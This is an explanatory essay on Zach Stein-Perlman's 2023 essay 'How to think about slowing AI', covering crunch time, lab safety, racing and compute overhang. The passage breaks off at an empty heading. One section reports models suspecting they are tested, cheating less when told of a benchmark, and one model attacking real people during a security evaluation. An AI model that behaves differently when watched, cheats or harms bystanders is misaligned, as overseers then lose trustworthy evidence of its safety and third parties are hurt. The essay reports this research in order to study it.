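# Zach Stein-Perlman's "How to think about slowing AI"

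## The post, the debate and the assumptions behind it

"How to think about slowing AI" is a short essay that Zach Stein-Perlman published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 September 2023. At the time he worked for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of artificial intelligence. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of them think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent loss, and by 2023 some were arguing for slowing AI development.

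Stein-Perlman agreed that delay could help. But he argued that "slowing AI" covers many different things, some of which would make a catastrophe more likely. Whether a slowdown helps depends on what kind it is, when it happens and who takes part. He thought that one careful company slowing down alone in 2023 would do harm, while all the leading companies slowing down together shortly before dangerous systems arrive would do a great deal of good.

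He proposes four variables for telling such cases apart: the time left before anyone deploys a system capable of catastrophe, the length of the last stretch of that time, the safety of the AI companies and institutes ("labs") that build such systems, and the readiness of the leading labs to coordinate instead of racing. He then uses them to judge seven scenarios.

### The open letter and the debate

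The occasion was an open letter to all AI labs, published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate halt of at least six months to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. Failing that, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter received 31,810 signatures.

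The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter, suggests the amount of computation in a training run as a practical measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". It acknowledges that the safety and governance work would take longer than six months, but says that six months is too short for other countries to catch up. These two answers are in tension, since a pause long enough to finish the work might also be long enough for rivals to gain ground. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from September 2025, has no fixed term. Its 134,015 signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

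Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, had brought the original appeal to the forum's readers a week after its publication. That September Ben West (2023), in *Debate series*, invited eleven people to argue about a pause there, each writing as an individual. He borrowed the format loosely from Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which several authors write essays on one question. Three posts opened the debate on 16 September:

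- David Manheim, of the research organisation ALTER, described what a pause would include and how it might work.
- Nora Belrose, of the open-source AI group EleutherAI, set out the risks of pausing.
- Thomas Larsen, of the Center for AI Policy, offered a concrete policy proposal.

After that, the plan was to publish one post a day. *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the forum's index of the event, lists Stein-Perlman's contribution on the second day. Other contributions came from the pause campaigner Holly Elmore, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Matthew Barnett of the forecasting group Epoch AI, Quintin Pope of Oregon State University and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab.

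West doubted that the debate would end in consensus but hoped that it would clarify the options. The essayist Scott Alexander (2023) summarized it that October in *Pause For Thought* and found that the participants had no agreed meaning for "pause". They all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible and whether it would help or do harm. Nobody defended the six-month version, although many of them had signed the letter. Alexander thought the letter was a compromise between positions, and that people had signed it to show support for one of them. Stein-Perlman had anticipated the confusion in a comment under West's announcement, where he advised readers that an undefined "pause" most likely meant a policy that stops training runs above a set amount of computation.

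### From twenty-two variables to four

The post is a digest of earlier work. In April 2023 Stein-Perlman published "Slowing AI: Foundations", a long list of considerations with brief notes on each. It contains 22 variables, and he meant it to be essentially complete at its level of generality. The quality of AI regulation, for instance, has no separate entry because he thought more basic variables could account for its effects. He admitted that the entries overlap and that a tree or graph might have suited them better than a list.

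Both pieces belong to a sequence of nine posts. On its contents page, *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman ranks the posts, calls the last three bad and recommends "How to think about slowing AI" as the best short introduction. He also calls "slowing AI" "often a bad conceptual handle" for the real goal, which includes delay, a longer final period before dangerous systems arrive, a focus on the risky kinds of AI and a number of side aims. Pursuing delay alone can damage the other aims. In "Foundations" he gives the example of labs that agree to spend less on computing now and then raise their spending faster later, so that progress slows early but speeds up when AI is more powerful.

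Each of the four variables in the short post gathers up several of the 22. The value of the final period, for example, has its own entry in the longer list, and further entries explain it by what safety researchers, policymakers and labs could do with the time. The variable for coordination combines an entry on cooperation with one on the number of labs near the frontier. Several other entries have no place among the four:

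- **Misuse.** Slower progress leaves people more time to do harm with AI before a more powerful system could prevent it.
- **Risks from outside AI.** Stein-Perlman has in mind mainly other dangerous technologies and war between great powers. Delay prolongs the exposure to both, and slowing AI may itself raise tension between the powers.
- **How well people use powerful AI.** Delay changes who ends up in control of it. States, for example, may become more involved as time passes. He does not say whether that would be an improvement.
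- **The type of system.** A measure that holds back one line of research may speed up another, such as whole-brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. Some routes are probably safer than others, but he does not know which.

Leaving out misuse and outside risks has a large effect on the argument because, unlike the four remaining variables, they are harms of delay itself. In the short post, a slowdown can do harm only by shortening the final period or by changing which labs lead and how they behave towards one another. Stein-Perlman can therefore say that an imaginary, perfectly uniform slowing of all dangerous AI would have "negligible downside". Anyone working from the full list would first have to estimate the omitted risks.

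### What the terms mean

Stein-Perlman defines dangerous AI as AI that would cause an existential catastrophe, and slowing AI as slowing progress towards dangerous AI. He lists computer vision, robotics, image generation, medical imaging, narrow game-playing and ordinary data analysis as kinds of AI that seem safe. He guesses that the only risky kinds may be large language models (the systems behind chatbots), some work in biology and chemistry, and some reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If he is right, governments could restrain the risky kinds and leave most other uses alone, though the risky kinds include the models on which the leading labs compete.

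All four variables refer to a critical system, which is an AI system whose deployment would cause an existential catastrophe if it is misaligned (pursues aims its developers did not intend), or which could carry out a pivotal act if it is aligned. A pivotal act is an action, made possible by a powerful aligned AI, that removes the danger from other AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, his AI Impacts colleague Grace (2022) ironically describes the thinking behind such acts as trying to prevent an AI from taking over the world and ruining it by building another that takes over first without ruining it. She thought the simpler option of not building the ruinous AI had received too little attention.

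Stein-Perlman warns that the concept of a critical system is a simplification. The abilities that could cause a catastrophe differ from those that could carry out a pivotal act. A model that could help someone design a deadly virus might be useless for stopping other developers' AI. Both outcomes also depend on the state of the world as well as the system, so better defences can make the same model less dangerous. Catastrophe, pivotal act and deployment are also matters of degree. For example, a company may use a model internally, then give it to a few customers, and only then sell it to everyone. He keeps the concept because having one point from which to measure time is useful.

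The alignment tax is the extra time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. Labs face this tax separately for each model. A lab that has several months before it must deploy a particular system can use that time to make it safe, but a lab with a rival close behind may feel that it cannot. Stein-Perlman again describes the tax as only one way of framing the problem.

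### What the argument takes for granted

Stein-Perlman puts most of his premises in the footnotes. He assumes that powerful AI will appear eventually, that safety mostly means raising the probability that it is aligned, and that alignment is hard enough for small changes in his variables to be very important.

If powerful AI will eventually come, any slowdown is a way of buying time. Alexander gives the usual reason for assuming it will come, which is that computers get cheaper and training methods more efficient, so a ban that now needs to cover only supercomputers would one day have to cover laptops. When he entered drastic limits on computing into a forecasting tool, its date for transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. Grace is less willing to treat technology as inevitable. She points out that hardly anyone pursues human cloning, and that American regulators banned human trials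 of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year. Her cases are better evidence that societies can hold back a valuable technology for decades than that they can do so forever, so they support the possibility of a long delay more than they challenge the assumption that powerful AI will eventually come. In an email that Alexander printed with his summary, Elmore asked him to consider that alignment might never succeed, in which case extra time for alignment research would not lead to a solution, and the value of a pause would lie in the years during which nobody dies.

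The post treats safety as alignment, which leaves out what people would do with an AI that obeys them. Readers who mainly fear a dictator or a single company controlling such an AI could accept every factual claim in the post and still rank the scenarios differently.

The third premise, about difficulty, holds only if alignment is moderately hard. A few more months would make little difference if alignment is easy enough for labs to manage without them, or if it would take a century. Marginal changes matter most when success is uncertain but within reach, and people disagree widely about whether that describes alignment. In remarks quoted by Alexander, Manheim concluded that nearly all the disagreement in the debate was about predictions rather than values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing.

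Stein-Perlman also says that he will not consider which scenarios are realistic or which measures anyone could bring about, though he calls such questions vital for deciding what to do. Manheim, who had commented on a draft, objected under the post that political outcomes depend on how negotiations proceed and who conducts them. Stein-Perlman agreed that thinking about end states was insufficient, but defended it as a necessary first step because it exposes real disagreements. That seems a fair defence, but since the post leaves out feasibility, when he calls something "great" he is not recommending that anyone campaign for it.

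### If other threats come first

One footnote shows how much the case for slowing AI can depend on its assumptions. Stein-Perlman remarks that if other threats arise before powerful AI does, or if weaker AI systems pose threats of their own, it is better for powerful AI to arrive faster. He does not elaborate, but the reasoning is that an aligned and very capable AI could protect humanity from engineered diseases or nuclear war, so delaying it would prolong humanity's exposure to those dangers.

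Alexander gives AI about a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world. Without AI, he thinks humanity is more likely than not to be dead or in steep decline within a hundred years, most likely through synthetic biology. His figures allow a rough calculation of whether waiting a year to build AI is worthwhile. An even chance of catastrophe over a century, spread equally across the years, is about 0.7 per cent a year. Suppose that an aligned AI would end this danger, and that an AI built today would have a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned. Waiting a year then loses 0.7 per cent of the 80 per cent chance of success, or a little under 0.6 percentage points. If a year of safety work cuts the risk of misalignment from 20 to 18 per cent, the gain is 2 points and waiting is clearly worth it. If the work cuts the risk only to 19.6 per cent, the gain is 0.4 points, which is less than the loss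 from waiting.

In general, waiting another year pays as long as

*s* × *q* > *r* × (1 − *q*),

where *q* is the current chance of misalignment, *s* the share of it that a year's work removes, and *r* the yearly risk from everything else. With *s* at a tenth and *r* at 0.7 per cent, the inequality holds until *q* has fallen to about 6.5 per cent, which takes ten or eleven years. The even spread probably overstates the early cost of delay, since Alexander expects most of the other troubles to need a few generations to become acute. He himself draws no accelerationist conclusion and thinks that short, well-designed pauses could improve the odds a good deal. Even so, the sum shows that outside threats do not settle the matter alone. Much depends on *s*, on how much safety a year of delay actually buys.

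Changing whose interests count moves the answer further. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people already alive, who will otherwise die of age or illness. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal without it. On this basis he finds that a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that for many settings of his model the best course is to move quickly and then pause briefly. Grace noted the same reason for speed in 2022, writing that a later arrival might be fine for posterity but could mean that the present generation dies. In the forum version of his paper, Bostrom says he left out the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake, which is Stein-Perlman's aim throughout.

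## More time, and why time near dangerous systems counts for more

Stein-Perlman's first variable is the time left until someone deploys a critical system. More time gives researchers longer to work on alignment, governments longer to act, and advocates more chances to demonstrate the risks of powerful AI to people who doubt them. His companion post on crunch time, part of *Slowing AI*, adds that labs and governments may come to hold more accurate beliefs about AI and act more consistently with those beliefs, and that the safety field can recruit. He thinks the government response looks helpful on average, but he does not take a good response for granted.

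The second variable is the length of crunch time, the period when AI is close to critical systems but nobody has deployed one. Deployment ends this period, so a lab that has built a critical system extends crunch time by holding it back. A month of crunch time adds as much to the total as any other month, but Stein-Perlman thinks it does more good than a month several years earlier.

### What changes near the end

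Time near dangerous systems counts for more partly because safety researchers will then have stronger models to study and a better idea of what a critical system looks like. A researcher who spent the 2010s on the safety of game-playing programs could not have known that chatbots would become the main concern, and some of today's work may also turn out to focus on the wrong kind of system.

Another reason is the alignment tax, the extra time needed to make a system safe. A lab cannot spend six months making a particular system safe before that system exists, so only time near the end can be used this way. This is the firmest of the reasons because it does not depend on any forecast about research or politics. Finally, governments and labs will probably be more aware of the danger by then and readier to act.

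Crunch time also has drawbacks. According to the companion post, the field will probably be more crowded, which reduces what any one organisation can achieve, though not necessarily what a month is worth to everyone together. The world may also be changing faster and be harder to understand. Many of the advantages depend on people realising that they are in crunch time. Stein-Perlman concludes that crunch time is broadly more valuable than the time before it, but that it is unclear how much more, even for a single goal.

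That size matters because some slowdowns lengthen the total time and shorten crunch time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that critical systems are 60 months away and that the last 12 months are crunch time. Labs pause for a year now, then partly catch up with the old trend and pass through the final stretch at one and a half times the normal speed, so that it lasts 8 months. Critical systems arrive after 66 months. Alternatively, labs carry on as usual and take 18 months over the final stretch, which also makes 66. Count an early month as one unit of value and a month of crunch time as five:

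| Invented example | No slowdown | Pause now | Slow at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before crunch time | 48 | 58 | 48 |
| Months of crunch time | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Total months | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Value in units | 108 | 98 | 138 |

The early pause gains ten early months and loses four late ones, which delays critical systems by half a year. It is still worse than no slowdown if a late month is worth more than two and a half early ones. If a late month is worth only twice as much as an early one, the pause is slightly better than no slowdown.

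Waiting to slow AI makes sense only if safety research becomes much more productive when dangerous systems are close, and if people can tell when they are close. Slowing now must also make slowing later less likely, since otherwise the world could do both. Stein-Perlman thinks it mostly does not, because a policy that slows dangerous AI today would make similar policies more likely in future. His main exception is a leading lab's lead over its rivals, which the lab can use only once.

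### Does safety research speed up?

In her contribution to the debate, Belrose opposed pausing altogether, but her argument supports the premise about research. She described alignment work as a feedback loop in which researchers observe how a model behaves, choose a correction and try it. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. As evidence, she cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had no general system to experiment on and produced theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, much of which she considered useless or misleading. She also expected each generation of well-tested models to help align the next if progress stayed gradual.

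The history is some evidence for this, but it covers only the change from having no capable language model to having one. It does not show that going from GPT-4 to something much stronger would bring a similar gain. The field also grew and received more funding over the same years, which would have improved its output anyway.

Greg Colbourn, commenting under *How to think about slowing AI*, did not expect research to become much more productive shortly before critical systems arrived, at least not enough to reduce the relative risk. He pointed to a backlog in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs internally. In 2023, researchers in the field were still mostly studying models the size of GPT-2 or smaller. He thought nobody should build anything more advanced until researchers understood the models they had.

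Another commenter distinguished two ways stronger models might help. Researchers might learn more about AI motives by studying them, once training went beyond predicting text from the internet. But the commenter thought it "outlandish" that the models could ever help as assistants with the harder parts of alignment. The commenter reasoned that people who delegate to helpers that may be incompetent or ill-intentioned need enough expertise to check the work, and that people with that expertise would not need the help.

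Early time is also useful for a reason that does not depend on models, though mainly for ideas that researchers can already test. Discarding a bad theory and finding a better one takes years, and a large budget at the end cannot shorten the process. But scientists usually give up a theory because evidence has accumulated against it, and in this field much of that evidence has to come from models that do not exist yet.

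By late 2026 AI was helping with research on a large scale, though mostly with research into making AI more capable. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

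Doubling the pace of progress would directly shorten crunch time, Stein-Perlman's second variable. If labs would once have taken 12 months to cross that stretch of capability, they would cross it in six, even without a pause followed by catch-up. Safety research would have to double its own pace to get the same amount done. Colbourn's phrase about relative risk is useful here because late time can be more productive per month and still be too short.

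The available measurements suggest that safety research may be gaining less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so labs can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warned that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much. In one of METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, a task close to safety research. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

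That is a poor result for anyone hoping to hand alignment over to AI soon, though designing evaluations is only one part of the work. Safety researchers also write code and run experiments, and the gains in programming should help them with that as much as they help anyone else. We still don't know whether alignment research as a whole has sped up by a tenth or by half, so the value of five in the table remains a guess.

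### Can anyone tell when crunch time begins?

In a footnote, Stein-Perlman wrote that the world was not in crunch time in September 2023. He thought people could predict crunch time "decently well (say) a year in advance" by noticing that AI systems had nearly dangerous capabilities.

One commenter wanted criteria that AI had not yet met but would very probably meet before dangerous systems arrived, and asked how, without them, anyone would know that crunch time had not already begun. Colbourn said that it had, especially since GPT-4, and asked which predictors Stein-Perlman was using that had not yet been triggered. He also thought there was some chance that the next generation of models would be critical, and that this was reason enough to act as if crunch time had begun.

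Stein-Perlman replied that by crunch time he mostly meant a time shortly before critical systems "in which alignment research is much more productive", and that this did not seem to have arrived. This definition is narrower than the one in the post, which mentions only closeness to critical systems, and it includes the disputed premise that research becomes much more productive. If Colbourn was right that it never does, crunch time in this sense would never come, however close the danger was, and a lab waiting for it would wait too long.

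Colbourn's argument from uncertainty does not depend on his being right about the date. On the scale of the invented example, a one-in-five chance that crunch time has already begun raises the expected value of a month now from 1 to 1.8. That is a reason to value early time more, though not as much as time that is certainly late. More than three years have since passed without a critical system, so Stein-Perlman seems to have been closer on the timing, though Colbourn had claimed only that the next generation might be critical.

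The forecast of a year's warning is harder to judge. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a January 2026 forecast that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra, who had by then joined METR, thought the January forecast much too conservative. But METR had so few very long tasks that the model's actual horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

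In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is close to Cotra's January figure, although the tasks differ. The trend was easier to predict than the reaction in March suggested. However, time horizon is a poor measure of how close a model is to causing a catastrophe.

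Forecasts of AI's effect on research did worse. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's report on Anthropic to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent. They now expect AI systems that outperform the best human research teams to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Yet by their estimate, the present speed-up came only five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a scenario that several of them published in April 2025. They had predicted the acceleration fairly well more than a year ahead, but by August 2026 they had largely stopped expecting it.

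Labs see signs of acceleration before anyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone fit a single jump in capability and an otherwise steady pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but, as METR disclosed, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain how to interpret much of it. If a company has a year's warning, a government that has to act may therefore have much less.

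Something like the criteria that the commenter wanted in 2023 now exists. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies if the company either observes such acceleration or expects it. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Both readings lead to the same formal result. But the threshold measures the speed of research, and a lab could cross it a few months or several years before building a critical system.

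### Models that suspect a test

To judge whether it has done enough of the extra work that alignment requires (the "alignment tax"), a lab must know how a system behaves as well as how powerful it is. But models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

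A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters mainly if it changes the model's behaviour. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how the awareness changed those choices, or by how much. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

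During a security evaluation in July 2026, the earlier Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people uninvolved in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

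Good behaviour under test has become weaker evidence of safety, which is a problem for the plan to use crunch time to make a particular system safe. Stein-Perlman's forecast relies on noticing what AI can do, and these results mostly don't affect that, since none of them shows a model hiding its abilities. They cast more doubt on the value of the extra months, because a lab might recognise crunch time correctly, stop for half a year to work on its model, and still be unable to tell whether the work had succeeded.

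## Who is slowed: safer labs, racing and compute overhang

How well a lab uses its last months depends on which lab it is and how close its rivals are. Stein-Perlman's third variable is the safety of the labs that develop critical systems. A safer lab can still cause a catastrophe, but it is more likely to slow down near the end, accept the sacrifices needed to make a system safe and deploy it cautiously. This variable improves if labs become safer, or if unsafe labs are slowed more than safe ones. A footnote adds that outside companies may also be central to safety, especially those that build tools and applications around the labs' models.

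The fourth variable is the labs' propensity to coordinate or avoid racing. The labs face something like a prisoner's dilemma, since a lab may refuse to slow down alone but still prefer all labs slowing down to none doing so. Stein-Perlman thinks agreement is easier when there are few leading labs, when they like and trust one another, and when they are in the same country or allied countries, partly because governments can then regulate them together. Coordinating once may also make it easier to coordinate again.

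Multipolarity, his word for many labs near the frontier with little lead time between them, works against all this. *Slowing AI* argues that a lab with a comfortable lead can slow down later, that leading labs coordinate more easily when they have such a lead, and that lead time may reduce racing, though he admits it is unclear how racing works. His longer list of considerations also suggests, less firmly, counting the decisions that could end the world if someone gets them wrong. If each lab with a critical system had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 14 per cent with three labs and 40 per cent with ten. The 5 per cent is invented, and the calculation treats the mistakes as independent. Labs that use similar methods would tend to make the same mistakes, so extra labs would add less risk than the calculation suggests.

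### Three ways to slow AI

Stein-Perlman considers which labs each of three measures would slow most. A temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP, about half the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, would stop the leaders while everyone else caught up to that limit. Making compute more expensive would slow all labs about equally. Reducing the spread of ideas would slow the followers most, because they learn from the leaders' published research, released models and leaks.

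He considers slowing safer labs or leading labs disproportionately to be worse than slowing everyone equally, and possibly worse than doing nothing. In 2023 he thought that the leading labs were also the relatively safe ones, so a cap would do both kinds of damage. If the most reckless lab were in the lead instead, a cap would let safer labs catch up with it, which would improve the third variable but worsen the fourth. He doesn't say how to weigh these effects against each other.

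### The American lead

The same problem arises between countries. Stein-Perlman's quickly written companion post, *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, lists the factors that determine whether American rules would slow American labs more than foreign ones, and how bad that would be. "China" in the post often means any foreign state, including Canada, since labs might move there to escape the rules.

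How unevenly a rule slows progress depends partly on what it requires. A rule that careful labs already follow does not slow them, but it does little for safety beyond binding careless labs and keeping careful ones from becoming much worse. A rule may also cover foreign labs, though Stein-Perlman thought China very unlikely to adopt it voluntarily and did not know how far the United States could enforce it abroad. If Chinese labs rely on American research, slowing American progress also slows theirs.

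If a rule slows American labs but not Chinese ones, the harm depends on how far China is from the frontier, how committed it is to getting there, and how well export controls keep advanced chips from it. Stein-Perlman's impression was that leading American labs were much safer than Chinese ones. He also thought it would be moderately worse for China to control powerful AI, but gave that less weight. A shrinking lead has indirect effects too, since the government might repeal a good rule in response and would have less lead time left for a stricter rule later.

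Stein-Perlman guessed that the government should "avoid slowing leading labs much". He thought it should instead adopt safety measures that do not affect speed, such as incident reporting and clearer liability. It should also slow foreign progress through export controls, better security and limits on publishing research and model weights. He said he would be more open to slowing the leading labs if he believed that foreign labs were further behind or that the leading labs' safety advantage was smaller.

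Foreign labs do not seem to be further behind than they were in 2023, when Colbourn guessed that the United States was at least one or two years ahead. In May 2026, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, a Commerce Department analysis put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. However, AI now progresses more in eight months than it did in 2023. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizons grow more than fourfold in that period.

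The Chinese labs' dependence on American ones may matter more than how far behind they are. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) also estimates a lag of about eight months. It says Chinese developers follow closely behind American models by training on their outputs or concentrating on areas where those models have succeeded, and concludes that Chinese progress might slow if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed. *America First*, a 2026 essay, also argues that coordinated pacing by American labs would probably slow open models from the rest of the world, and adds that labs could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. Its author calls this speculation. Holding back releases while research continues protects a lab's lead but does little to delay dangerous AI.

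The leading American labs now have hardly any lead over one another. In spring 2026 Second Thoughts judged OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call and Google unable to keep up, but by late 2026 Google was again competing for the top position. As in 2023, the leading labs are few and American. But a lab that stops on its own now falls behind almost at once, and the American labs can use their months of lead over China only if they act together.

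The companies' promises follow the same logic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. This support depends on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms, and none of the three companies has offered to go first. The index also found that these companies and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous thresholds.

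### How safe are the leaders?

In 2023 Stein-Perlman called the leading labs "luckily safety-conscious", naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and, with a "maybe", Anthropic. He later examined this premise in detail by collecting actions that labs could take to improve safety and evaluating the labs against them, for a website described in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. In a later version of the site, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies on criteria that included how much they share about risks and whether they plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon and safety being hard. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he was uneasy about the percentages and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, but defended the numbers as much better than nothing.

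The table sets some of his scores beside the grades that seven outside experts gave for the Future of Life Institute in July 2026.

| Company | Overall grade, 2026 | Existential safety grade, 2026 | Sharing risk information, 2025 | Planning, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 35% | 14% |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 32% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 13% | 26% |
| Meta | D+ | F | 0% | 0% |
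| xAI | F | F | 28% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0% | 0% |

The three labs he named in 2023 still rank highest overall, so his claim about their relative safety has held up fairly well. But the rankings partly measure openness. Information sharing is one of the index's six domains, and neither xAI nor DeepSeek answered its survey. The index also omits Moonshot, one of the most capable Chinese developers.

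The results are poor in absolute terms. OpenAI scored zero for planning, as did xAI and DeepSeek, and no company got better than a D+ for existential safety. This weakens the argument for protecting the leaders' position. If a C-grade lab would probably fail to align a critical system, it matters less that an F-grade lab might build one first.

Security affects both variables, since anyone who steals a leading model's weights also removes much of its developer's lead. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported in 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, so their case for safety depended on blocking dangerous answers and preventing theft of the weights. Yet some of the companies did not even claim to be secure against hacker groups. The companies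 had previously claimed that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, and he had judged that their test reports did not support this.

### What a cap on compute stores up

Critics of a pause often warn of a compute overhang. People use the phrase in several incompatible ways, and in *Taboo “compute overhang”* Stein-Perlman advised them to avoid or define it. When he asked some friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, a concept he did not find useful. His own definition, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, is the extent to which leading labs could quickly raise capabilities, mainly by scaling up training compute, if they wanted to and were allowed to.

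Suppose labs would normally increase the compute in their largest training runs tenfold each year, but for two years a government rule allows them only to double it each year. After two years they have reached 4 times the starting level instead of 100 times, a 25-fold gap. The government then lifts the rule. Growth in the third year depends on how progress works. In one simple model, labs return to an underlying curve as soon as they can. In the other, they resume growing at the old rate from wherever they stopped.

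| Training compute (start = 1) | No cap | Full catch-up | Old rate resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year two | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| End of year three | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Growth during year three | 10-fold | 250-fold | 10-fold |

If labs fully catch up to the original curve, the cap causes no lasting delay, and about two and a half years of growth happen in one. If growth resumes at the old rate, labs stay about 17 months behind that curve, without a burst of faster growth.

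A cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if labs can scale up quickly and get correspondingly stronger models, and if the cap ends suddenly or labs evade it. A stable cap that nobody can evade causes no burst of progress, however much unused hardware builds up. A cap might end suddenly because it has an expiry date, a court strikes it down, or a foreign breakthrough alarms the government. Stein-Perlman thought a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable. He advised people designing a cap to decide beforehand what will follow it, such as safety tests during large training runs or a limit that rises gradually.

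Even if a cap ended suddenly, Stein-Perlman expected labs to catch up only partially. A lab will make better use of a 10^28 FLOP run if it did a 10^27 run the year before. Better models also lead to further progress, since they bring in revenue, investment, talent and data and can speed up research. A paused lab misses some of that and cannot recover all of it afterwards. He did not know where between the two simple models the truth lies.

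One reader objected that a cap might make things worse by forcing labs to look for much more efficient methods, which would also work on larger machines. Stein-Perlman doubted that labs were neglecting such methods while they were free to scale up. The reader thought labs were looking for efficiency, but mostly for small, reliable improvements. Neither had much evidence, and Stein-Perlman said he would change his mind if people at major labs disagreed with him.

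### The lead and the overhang

How much a lab catches up after a cap ends determines both the overhang and the lead time it loses, though these are usually presented as two separate drawbacks. For example, a lab that is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival might stop for 9 months while the rival carries on. If the lab later recovers a share *c* of the progress it missed, it ends up with a lead of 12 − 9(1 − *c*) months and makes 9*c* months of extra progress in a burst. Full catch-up restores the 12-month lead but produces a 9-month burst, while no catch-up avoids the burst but leaves a lead of only 3 months. At *c* = ½, the lead is 7½ months and the burst is 4½.

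A critic can therefore argue that a pause has some of each harm, but cannot add the worst case of one to the worst case of the other. If a cap applies to everyone, rivals with enough money and chips may also scale up suddenly when it ends, so rapid scaling would preserve the leaders' position only if they had more hardware than their rivals. Of Stein-Perlman's three measures, only the cap creates an overhang. More expensive compute and slower diffusion of ideas leave nothing for labs to use suddenly, which is why he called the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang "far too strong".

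### How much would labs catch up?

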